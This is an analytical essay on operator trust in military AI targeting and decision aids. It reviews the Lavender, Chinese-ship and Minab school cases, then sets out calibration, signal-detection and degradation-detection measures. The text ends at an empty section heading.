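Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to the journalist Yuval Abraham as software that scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In his article, published by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024, they said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and that he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the description of Israeli personnel as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong in up to 10% of cases.

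The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, they relied heavily on Lavender, but this does not show that they overestimated it. According to Abraham's sources, the 10% error figure came from a manual check of several hundred cases, after which the army approved general use of the lists. An officer who believed that the software was right nine times in ten would have had well-calibrated trust, at least on average. The 20-second check was also nearly useless, because it could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a male civil defence worker whose movements or contacts resembled a militant's. Officers would have needed more time and other evidence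 to catch such errors, and it was up to commanders to decide whether to provide them.

A competing explanation for Lavender's use is that commanders chose how much confidence to require. A score produces a target only once someone sets a threshold, and one of Abraham's sources said that the number of targets kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for being a Hamas operative. If this explanation is right, commanders accepted the errors in exchange for a longer list, and better-calibrated officers would have changed little.

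The two explanations can also work together. If a strict threshold yields 20,000 names, 95% of them correct, and a looser one yields 37,000 names, 90% of them correct, only about 84% of the 17,000 added names are correct. An officer who applies the overall 90% to every name will over-trust the system on the names that the commander added by loosening the threshold. This is a failure of resolution, and a display that showed only the average would encourage it.

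Settling the dispute would require the thresholds in force on each date, the error rate at each score and the number of names that officers rejected, none of which the Israeli military has published. The officers' testimony fits bad rules better than over-trust, because they described a permissive procedure whose error rate their superiors knew. That rate is itself uncertain, because the people who did the check could only compare Lavender's output with other intelligence, and a rate measured at one threshold may not hold at another.

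### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed in September that the report was false and that AI had played a part in it. In Keating's account of their story, an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. The military was preparing to board the ship and had aircraft in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. One source believed the incident "almost started a war".

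It is premature to call this automation bias. Keating thinks it looks like a textbook case, but he also acknowledges that nobody has explained publicly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. The AI may have invented the cargo, mistranslated a document, or accurately summarised a bad source. An analyst could catch some of these errors by opening the original document, but not all. It is also unclear how much time the analyst had.

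The officers who planned the boarding were relying on an intelligence report and may not have known that AI had contributed to it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. If she is right, calibrating the analyst's trust would protect only the first person in the chain. Everyone who then relies on the analyst's report needs to know which statements came from a machine and whether anyone checked them.

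The public record clearly supports bad data as an explanation in this case, while over-trust is a plausible guess. It also shows that someone found the error before the boarding, but nobody has said what prompted that person to look.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command platform. Critics soon claimed that overreliance on AI had caused errors.

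It is unclear what Maven contributed to this strike. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the platform combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified which American unit was best placed to strike a target, and generated plans for the attack. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, 2026) that the school was already labeled a military target when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed it to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

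That label was about ten years out of date. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in the same compound, but images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the war, but investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the relevant computer systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's account of a *Los Angeles Times* story.

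Figures on Maven's ability to recognise objects are of little help in understanding the mistake at Minab. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. These figures would give an operator good reason to doubt Maven if it identified a tank through cloud. But the mistake at Minab was to treat a school as part of a military base because it once had been, and even perfect image recognition would still have found a building at the expected location.

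Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in important databases that information about potential targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If this is right, the commanders relied too much on the target list and ignored a correct warning about it. Trust in automation is therefore an incomplete description of their error, because the part of the automation that warned them was working.

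The warnings may have been so common that people had stopped heeding them, as operators do with alarms that are usually false. Cohen's sources do not say how many targets carried one. If most did, commanders had to choose between delaying the opening attack and accepting old data for hundreds of sites. In that case, those who decided to go ahead would have judged the risk acceptable when they had reason to know that the data was poor.

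Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that reviewers with outdated information had little cause to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. This is compatible with Cohen's account if the reviewers were further down the chain than the people who waived the warnings. A reviewer could then have made a reasonable judgment from outdated data that a commander had wrongly decided not to update.

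Nobody has published how long anyone spent on the school. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but staff can work in parallel and planners can prepare targets months ahead. If each target needed half an hour of fresh review, the whole list would take 500 hours, or one day for about 21 people working without a break. The time available for each target therefore depended partly on staffing. Around the same period, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians cut most of its staff and dropped a records database while it developed an AI assistant. The staff cuts may have removed people who would have questioned the target, but no public evidence connects the cuts to this strike.

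Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the same statement, he praised AI for reducing work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that human approval was enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). People do seem to have made the decision to strike at Minab, but they either lacked current information or went ahead despite warnings that it was old.

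The official findings may change this picture. The investigator submitted them to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the strike may have been a war crime, but that legal question does not depend on whether anyone over-trusted Maven. The record so far supports the view that bad data was the immediate cause and that it went uncorrected because of a bad decision to bypass the warnings. Over-reliance on AI remains an allegation. Logs showing who saw the warnings and how often reviewers rejected Maven's suggestions would help considerably in testing it.

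Palantir's response fits the same explanation. Keating reports that the company has upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation. This should catch some old data, but it will achieve little if commanders can bypass the result as easily as they reportedly did the earlier warnings.

### What incidents cannot show

People investigate incidents because something went wrong, so a collection of incidents contains few cases in which trust was justified. It can show that operators often relied heavily on the machine before an accident. It cannot show how often heavy reliance leads to one:

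accident rate under heavy reliance = accidents under heavy reliance ÷ all occasions of heavy reliance

Incident reports cover only the cases in which unchecked reliance on automation ended badly, so they cannot show how often it does. Drivers who look at their phones while Autopilot steers correctly generate no crash reports, and an analyst whose unchecked AI summary happens to be right does not appear in the news.

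The Patriot is unusual because some figures exist for its successes as well as its failures. According to the Defense Science Board's task force, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003 and probably destroyed all of them. They also hit two friendly aircraft, so 18% of the 11 engagements were against the wrong side. But the task force also estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, and measured against those, the failure rate was tiny. The first figure is more relevant to a crew deciding whether to fire, because by then the system has already classified the target as hostile. In the nine successes, crews relied on the same software and had much the same training, so an inquiry that looked only at the two friendly aircraft would have made reliance on the Patriot seem foolish.

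Justified distrust is just as hard to count. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer warning of an American missile launch was false. His decision became widely known only after the Cold War. Most correct overrides involve much smaller decisions and leave at most a line in a log. Wrong overrides may also go unnoticed. If an analyst rejects a correct identification and the enemy vehicle drives away, nobody may ever learn that the software was right.

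Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Cohen reports that in early July the Pentagon had still not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the third stage of the standard damage assessment for Minab, which is a full review of the imagery and other intelligence. An American official told him that the separate investigation had replaced it. Even a complete review of Minab would cover only one strike, which is already known to have been a mistake. To learn how often Maven's users were right to rely on it, the military would also have to check a random sample of the strikes that nobody complained about.

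## Measuring the gap between trust and performance

Checking a random sample of uneventful strikes would show how often a targeting system was right. To measure calibration, an analyst also has to know how often the operators expected it to be right, and then subtract one figure from the other:

gap = trust − performance

The gap is the performance an operator expects from a system minus its actual performance, so a positive gap is over-trust and a negative gap is under-trust. An operator who expects a classifier to be right 90% of the time, when it is right 75% of the time, over-trusts it by 15 percentage points. The subtraction makes sense only if both numbers are on the same scale and describe the same kind of case, and many studies of trust do not meet that condition.

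### What the two numbers require

Trust has to be measured as a probability that the operator states. An answer to "How many of the system's next 100 labels will be correct?" can be checked against the results, unlike an answer to "How much do you trust this system?" Performance has to be measured as verified accuracy, the share of the system's outputs found correct when someone later checked them. Those checks have to cover the conditions the operator was asked about, so accuracy at a test range on a clear day can't be compared with an operator's expectations about fog.

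An operator's trust can look too high or too low depending on what "correct" means. Suppose a system screens 100 radar tracks, ten of them hostile. It labels 12 tracks hostile, but only eight of those are, so it misses two hostile tracks. Its accuracy, the share of all its labels that are right, is 94%. Its precision, the share of its hostile labels that are right, is 67%, and its recall, the share of hostile tracks that it catches, is 80%. An operator who expects the system to be correct 80% of the time under-trusts its labels overall by 14 percentage points, over-trusts its hostile labels by 13, and is right about the share of hostile tracks it catches.

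In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in Britain to rate an AI's verdicts on 15 images of skin lesions. Average trust in the verdicts was about 70 out of 100, which was close to the accuracy of the verdicts participants had seen but significantly different from the precision and recall. Scores on a 30-item trust questionnaire were closest to recall. Whether participants were well calibrated therefore depended on how trust was measured and which performance metric it was compared with, and Ventura and colleagues suspect that the matches were partly chance. They also found that participants barely distinguished between trusting a verdict and thinking it accurate (correlation 0.87). Asking people to estimate accuracy instead of rating their trust therefore seems to lose little, and their estimates can be checked against the actual accuracy.

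Some researchers assess calibration without measuring performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reports a study in which the researchers had not measured the system's performance, so they asked users whether their trust matched it. They accurately call the result "self-assessed" calibration, but someone who over-trusts a system will presumably also think their trust is about right. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that judging the balance between trust and capability is more informative than measuring it. Its example of good calibration is a driver who gets ready to take over because they expect the car to ask. An observer might well judge one driver correctly this way, but could not say how large a gap was or whether training had halved it.

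### Why a questionnaire score will not do

Most trust questionnaires measure more than whether people expect the system to be right. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to make one of them, the Human-Computer Trust Scale, easier to interpret. This scale has nine statements that people rate from 1 to 5. Two concern the system's competence, two its risks, three whether it acts in the user's interest, and two whether laws and regulations protect the user. The trust score is the average rating, after reversing the risk ratings.

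An officer who thinks a targeting system is flawless might give it full marks for competence but also strongly agree that using it is risky and could have negative consequences, as is true of any weapon. If the officer answers the other five statements neutrally, the score is 3.0, the middle of the scale, which is the same score as someone who answers every statement neutrally.

Beltrão and colleagues propose that scores of 3.61 and above indicate over-trust. They based this on 938 people who watched short videos about facial recognition for policing or payments, filled in the scale and then described their trust in words. Those who said they trusted the system completely had the highest scores, and the researchers treated complete trust as a sign of over-trust without measuring how accurate either system was. Converting the score to a percentage does not make it comparable with accuracy.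 A score of 3.61 is 65% of the way from 1 to 5, so subtracting a system accuracy of 90% would give a gap of −25 points, and the same person would be over-trusting according to the questionnaire but under-trusting according to the subtraction. Beltrão and colleagues offer their ranges only as a starting point, and the scale can still be useful for comparing groups judging the same system.

*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring trust, reliance and system capability on ratio scales, which have a true zero and equal units, so researchers can compare them directly. A stated probability meets this requirement.

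"Relative trust" is easy to confuse with the gap between trust and performance. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study of face matching, calculates it by subtracting people's confidence in their own ability from their trust in the software, both rated from 0 to 10. The result may help to predict whether people will rely on the software, but it cannot show whether they should rely on it, because it doesn't include how well the software performs.

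### Easy tracks, hard tracks and resolution

An average gap of zero can hide large errors. Suppose a system labels 100 tracks, 80 of them easy and 20 hard, perhaps because the hard ones are distant or partly jammed. It is right on 78 of the easy tracks and 12 of the hard ones, or 90% overall. An operator who expects it to be right 90% of the time on every track has an average gap of zero. But the system is right on 97.5% of easy tracks and only 60% of hard ones, so the operator under-trusts it by 7.5 points on easy tracks and over-trusts it by 30 points on hard ones. These errors cancel out in the average because there are four times as many easy tracks.

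This operator also passes the usual technical test of calibration, which is that the system should be right on 90% of the occasions when the operator says 90%. What the operator lacks is resolution, because their trust stays the same however hard the track is. The Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability forecasts, separates the two. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct label as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. It breaks down into

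Brier score = calibration error − resolution + u

where u depends only on how often the system is right, and is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 here. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the accuracy of the labels that received it. Resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy of those labels and the overall accuracy. For an operator who gives easy and hard tracks different probabilities, it is

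0.8 × (0.975 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.9)² = 0.0225

The table compares three operators supervising the same system.

| Operator | Trust on easy tracks | Trust on hard tracks | Average gap | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Accurate | 97.5% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| Gloomy | 80% | 40% | −18 points | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.1000 |

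The gloomy operator has the worst Brier score but may be more useful than the uniform one. If each has time to check only 20 labels, and checking a wrong label always reveals the error, the gloomy operator will check the hard tracks and find eight of the ten errors. The uniform operator has no reason to pick one track over another and will find two on average.

People can improve their calibration without improving their resolution. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, before and after practising with an AI that was 94% accurate. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were cautious for such an accurate system. When this group then worked without the AI, their calibration error fell by about a third, but their resolution did not improve credibly more than that of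 the other groups. They seem mainly to have learned to give less extreme answers. The same could happen with trust, although the study tested judgments about cells, not about a machine's reliability. A warning that makes operators lower every estimate of a system's reliability by ten points could close the average gap between trust and performance without making them better at choosing what to check.

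Measuring resolution requires verifying enough cases of each kind. If 12 of 20 labels on hard tracks are correct, the 95% confidence interval for true accuracy runs from 39% to 78%, so the over-trust could be anywhere from 12 to 51 points. Narrowing the accuracy interval to five points either side would take about 370 checked hard tracks. Any error in the estimate of trust also carries over into the gap. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) traced two faults in a prototype to its reliance on the difference between two estimates.

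### Following and rejecting advice

Researchers can record what operators do instead of asking them about trust. If the system gives a recommendation and someone later establishes the right answer, there are four possible outcomes.

| | System was right | System was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator followed it | Correct reliance | Over-reliance |
| Operator rejected it | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

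The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator followed, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right ones that the operator rejected. Both are necessary because an operator can get a zero on either one by rejecting or accepting every recommendation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 experiments that used measures of this type. They argue that trust ratings are a poor substitute, since a person may rate a system highly just because it agrees with them.

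Another problem, also seen in the West Point experiment, is that an operator whose answer matches the recommendation may have reached it alone. Suppose a cadet identifies 75 of 100 aircraft correctly, then sees a correct recommendation for each one. If the cadet keeps those 75 answers and switches on ten of the other 25, the final answers match 85 recommendations, but only ten of those matches come from switching.

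The solution is to record the operator's answer before the advice appears and then count only the cases in which the two differ. Relative AI reliance is how often the operator switched to the right answer when the operator was wrong at first and the system was right. For the cadet it is ten out of 25, or 40%. Relative self-reliance is how often the operator kept the right answer when the operator was right at first and the system was wrong. About half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used these measures.

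However, Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they must give their own answer before seeing it. Weapon operators often see the software's label at the same moment as the track, so experiments that ask for a first answer may underestimate how often operators would follow a wrong label. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used this two-step design and 20 used novices.

A high over-reliance rate does not prove that the operator acted unreasonably, because an operator who cannot tell which labels are wrong may do best to accept them all.

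### Telling targets apart and readiness to say "hostile"

An operator who labels many friendly aircraft hostile may be unable to tell the two apart, or may be able to but prefer a false alarm to a missed threat. More practice with radar tracks could help in the first situation, while the second calls for different instructions. Signal detection theory separates them by using two rates. The hit rate H is the share of hostile tracks that the operator calls hostile, and the false alarm rate F is the share of friendly tracks that the operator calls hostile. Then

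d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the ability to tell targets apart, and is zero for someone who is guessing. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence that the operator demands before saying "hostile", and is negative for someone who says it readily. An operator with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2 and a c of zero. One with 98% hits and 50% false alarms also has a d′ of about 2, but a c of about −1. They are equally good at telling targets apart, although the second would fire on three times as many friendly aircraft.

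The best criterion depends on how common threats are and what mistakes cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, the operator should say "hostile" only when the evidence is more likely to come from a hostile track than from a friendly one by a factor of at least

(friendly tracks ÷ hostile tracks) × (cost of firing on a friend ÷ cost of missing a threat)

When one track in 100 is hostile, and firing on a harmless track is as bad as failing to fire on a hostile one, an operator should fire only if the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to come from a hostile track as from a harmless one. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had probably learned to fire on too little evidence for a war in which almost every apparent anti-radiation missile was a false alarm, and better radar skills would not have corrected that.

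When an operator has an automated aid, reliance appears as a shift in the criterion. Someone who relies on the aid needs less evidence of their own to say "hostile" after the aid has said it, and more after the aid has said "friendly". The size of the shift shows how much weight the aid gets. Whether the aid helps is a separate matter, which depends on the d′ of operator and aid together. If their errors are independent, the best possible value is

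d′(team) = √(d′(operator)² + d′(aid)²)

An operator with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2 could therefore reach 2.5 together. With equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, they would be right about 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the operator alone and 84% for the aid alone. But in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, participants' sensitivity with an aid fell well short of the statistical ideal and was closest to what the two least efficient strategies the researchers considered would produce. Participants did about equally well whether the aid gave a graded judgment or a plain yes or no, so they apparently gained little from the extra information.

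These measures need many trials in which the true identity of every track is known, including the tracks the operator let pass. Such trials are easy to arrange in a simulator, but a real campaign may have too few hostile tracks to estimate a hit rate.

### Estimating trust from behaviour

Operators cannot keep stopping to state probabilities during an attack, so it would help to infer their trust from what they do. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* infers trust this way in an experiment with a drone that looked for potholes. In bad weather, the automatic inspection became less reliable than the participants' own, but participants who received no prompts to reconsider kept using it as much as before. The researchers concluded that these participants over-trusted it.

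Whether people use automation puts a limit on how much they might trust it, but doesn't show the exact level. Suppose people use automation whenever they trust it more than themselves. A participant who expects to be right 50% of the time alone and leaves the automation on might expect it to be right 55% of the time, or 95%. They might also have left it on to save effort.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, built a more detailed model. They asked 51 people to supervise a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. The supervisors could spread the robots out to cover ground faster or bring them closer together to make detection more certain. They also did subtraction problems and reported whenever their trust went up or down. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused until they made one.

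The model updates trust at each step:

T(next) = A × T(now) + B × P + G

P is the swarm's recent rate of finding survivors minus its average rate so far, and A, B and G are constants fitted to the data. The constants take one set of values when the swarm is doing worse than usual and another when it is doing better, so trust can fall faster than it rises. Another equation predicts changes to the formation from the supervisor's trust. In principle, a machine could use it in reverse to infer trust from those changes. Williams and colleagues instead tested predictions made from the swarm's performance, checking them against each person's reports in a later session.

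Supervisors fell into three clusters. About 59% responded to good and bad spells at fairly similar speeds, 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% lost it slowly and regained it quickly. Using one set of constants for everybody gave a larger maximum error than fitting constants to each person. The constants for the two smaller clusters gave an even smaller maximum error, which Williams and colleagues attribute to individual models fitting the quirks of a single session. But they compared the worst prediction in each group, and the worst prediction among about four people will usually be better than the worst among 51.

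For the supervisors who lost trust quickly, B was negative, so taken literally, the equation means good performance by the swarm would lower their trust. Something other than the number of survivors found was probably affecting them. The model was also trained on self-reports, so it reproduces any errors in them. Its trust score starts from the average of a 14-item questionnaire and moves in steps of five points. Because this score does not forecast how many survivors the swarm will find, subtracting the swarm's success rate from it would not measure the gap between trust and performance. Lebiere and colleagues' model of memory comes closer to measuring that gap, because it reproduces people's decisions to rely on an aid and contains an estimate of the aid's reliability.

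Operators' use of automation can be a poor measure of their trust in it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army report, describes an experiment in which 17 aviators handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither their general inclination to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They switched it on more often for tasks that needed continuous adjustment, and accepted more offers of automation when their workload was high. They also used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. An algorithm that inferred their trust from their use of automation would have mostly measured their workload.

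With only 17 people and five-minute trials, Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate relationship. They asked about trust before the session and after each trial, and this timing may also matter. In an experiment by Hartzler, a researcher at the defence contractor CAE USA, participants reported their trust during the task, and behaviour that indicated trust was more common when they reported high trust. It is probably safest to combine behavioural measures of trust with occasional direct questions and a record of workload.

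### Whether calibrated operators perform better

Measuring calibration is less useful if calibration has little effect on results, and two studies suggest that the effect may be small. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) had 155 students screen X-ray images with an automated aid whose reliability changed. They measured how accurately each student perceived the aid's reliability, and how closely the student's perceptions and trust followed the changes. Only the accuracy of perception was significantly related to performance. Together, the measures explained 9% of the variance in task performance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.3, and 4% of the variance in detecting the aid's failures. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), Bauhs and Cooke reported in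 1994 that information about an expert system improved users' calibration but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Part of the explanation is that trust affects results only when it changes a decision. If operators in the 100-track example would be right on 70% of tracks alone, whether easy or hard, those who trust the system at 75%, 90% or 99% throughout will all follow every label and get 90 tracks right, although their average gaps are −15, 0 and +9 points. An operator who knows that the system is right on only 60% of hard tracks will do those by hand and get 78 easy tracks and 14 hard ones right, for a total of 92. Excellent resolution therefore adds two correct tracks in 100. It adds eight if the system's accuracy on hard tracks falls to 30%, because the operators who follow every label will then get 84 right, while the one who does the hard tracks by hand will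 still get 92.

This does not fully answer Merritt and colleagues, because their aid did change and the students who followed the changes did not perform significantly better. Perhaps they were not skilled enough at reading X-rays to do better when they stopped relying on it. Whatever the reason, a small gap is poor evidence that a crew will make good decisions, so a military that wants to know whether it will has to measure the decisions as well.

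### The case against trust as a target

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to calibrated trust as a goal. They describe a hiker in fog, with a storm approaching, who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is injured. The hiker's trust in the answer was justified but did not lead to a good decision, because the hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced.

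Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes sense only in what decision theorists call a small world, where the options and possible outcomes are known and the AI's answer can be compared with a correct one. Many real decisions belong to a large world, in which people are still working out what they want and what could happen. The AI may even change the user's goals, and with them the standard for judging its advice. Benk and Sokol regard relying on an AI as one of several strategies for coping with uncertainty, and think researchers who measure only reliance overlook the choice of strategy. They want AI tools to also help people structure the decision.

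One reply is that researchers could define the decision more carefully, by specifying the value of every outcome and comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once the problem is settled. They are right, but much of what weapon software handles is already settled in this sense. A track is either an airliner or a missile, and investigators can usually find out which. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and their alternative does not yet include a way to measure whether a decision process was good.

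The objection has more force once the software's output becomes part of a decision to attack. Some of the questions people then have to decide still have correct answers, such as what the building at Minab was being used for, so a military could measure trust in the target list separately. But no later inspection can establish whether destroying a real military target justifies the expected civilian deaths, so that judgment has no accuracy rate to compare with people's trust.

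## Noticing that a system has become less accurate

In silent degradation, a system becomes less accurate without any alert, so trust that was calibrated becomes over-trust. The operator has to infer the decline from the system's errors, which also occur when its accuracy hasn't changed.

### Why accuracy falls without an alert

In war, the enemy has a reason to make the system less accurate. Troops who learn that a drone's software recognises tanks by their outline can drape netting over their tanks or park decoys in the open. Dirty lenses and bad weather can also reduce accuracy, and bad weather reportedly cut Maven's by more than half. A classifier usually still labels a foggy image, and it can give a wrong label a high confidence score. The system will alert operators only if engineers foresaw the change and built something to detect it.

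A system's overall accuracy can also fall because hard cases become more common, even if it performs as well as before on each kind of case. The system that was right on 97.5% of easy radar tracks and 60% of hard ones averaged 90% because only a fifth of the tracks were hard. If jamming makes half of them hard, its accuracy falls to 79%. An operator who knows the figures for easy and hard tracks can adjust at once, but one who remembers only the 90% average now overestimates the system's accuracy by 11 points.

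Software updates can also make a system less accurate, and people tend to assume that an update is an improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse, and a finding that just telling users about an update helped to repair their trust after a failure. Such an announcement may do harm if the update did not fix the fault.

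People's decisions can get much worse before they adapt to less accurate advice. In an experiment reported in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), 70% of participants' final moves in a decision task were advantageous while the AI's advice was good. After the researchers lowered the quality of the advice, the figure fell to 21% over the next five trials, then rose to 33% over the five after that. The accuracy of participants' unaided first choices hardly changed, so the decline came from how they used the advice. Of the 48 participants who had done well enough beforehand to be compared, only four returned to within 10% of their earlier level by the end.

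### The phone-screen experiment

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied much smaller drops in quality than that one. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people each completed 12 scenarios with an automated aid that inspected smartphone screens for scratches. Each scenario began with a training phase, usually of 60 screens, in which the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 screens, the aid either stayed as accurate or became 5 or 10 percentage points less accurate. Its errors were false alarms in half of the scenarios and missed scratches in the other half. Participants checked the aid's individual outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its overall reliability had permanently declined.

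Tan and colleagues used these button presses to estimate how much accuracy had to drop for half of the participants to report a failure by a given point.

| Screens since training | Loss needed if the aid started at 75% | Loss needed if the aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
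| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The figures for 20 screens are extrapolations, because the largest loss in the experiment was 10 points. The data do indicate that most people had not noticed a 10-point loss after 20 screens. The fitted model gives about a 14% chance that a typical participant had reported it by then, whichever accuracy level the aid started from. This is unsurprising, because an aid that is right 90% of the time makes an average of two errors in 20 screens, and four after a 10-point loss.

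By the hundredth screen, the aid that started at 90% had to lose about two points more than the other one before half of the participants reported a failure. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record leads people to treat the first errors as chance. On this reading, a very reliable system makes its operators worse at noticing its decline. But a low threshold is not necessarily a good one, since somebody who presses the button at random will also press it after small losses. The model behind the table shows how often participants pressed it when nothing had changed:

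log-odds of a report = intercept + slope × loss in points

At 100 screens, the intercept is −0.788 and the slope is 0.312 for the aid that started at 75% accuracy, compared with −2.359 and 0.514 for the one that started at 90%. When an aid has lost no accuracy, only the intercept remains. Converting the intercepts from log-odds shows that a typical participant had a 31% chance, or 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.788), of reporting a failure in the 75% aid when it had not deteriorated, and a 9% chance for the 90% aid.

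| Actual loss | Chance of a report by screen 100, aid started at 75% | Chance of a report by screen 100, aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

In signal detection terms, these percentages imply a sensitivity (d′) to a five-point loss of about 1.0 with the 75% aid and 1.5 with the 90% aid, and a criterion of about 0 and 0.6 respectively. So participants were better at telling a real loss from bad luck when the aid had started at 90%, but they also required more evidence before reporting one. Five extra errors are easier to notice with the 90% aid because its number of errors in 100 outputs typically varies by chance by only three either way, compared with about four for the 75% aid.

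False reports matter because real losses of accuracy may be uncommon. If an aid's accuracy falls by five percentage points in one of every ten stretches of 100 screens and holds steady in the rest, about 42% of failure reports will be right for the aid that starts at 90% accuracy, but only 20% for the one that starts at 75%.

Participants varied widely in how readily they reported a failure. One who was one standard deviation readier than average to press the button had a 75% chance of falsely reporting a failure in the 75% aid. For one who was equally far in the cautious direction, the chance was 6%. Two careful people watching the same system could easily disagree about whether it had become worse. A unit that relies on its operators to report degradation therefore needs to agree on how much evidence justifies a report.

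These participants had an easier job than a weapon operator in at least two respects. They knew they were looking for a decline, and it occurred in two-thirds of the scenarios. They could also inspect the screen for a scratch, whereas an air-defence operator who accepts a label usually has nothing so definite to check.

### Judging from a handful of cases

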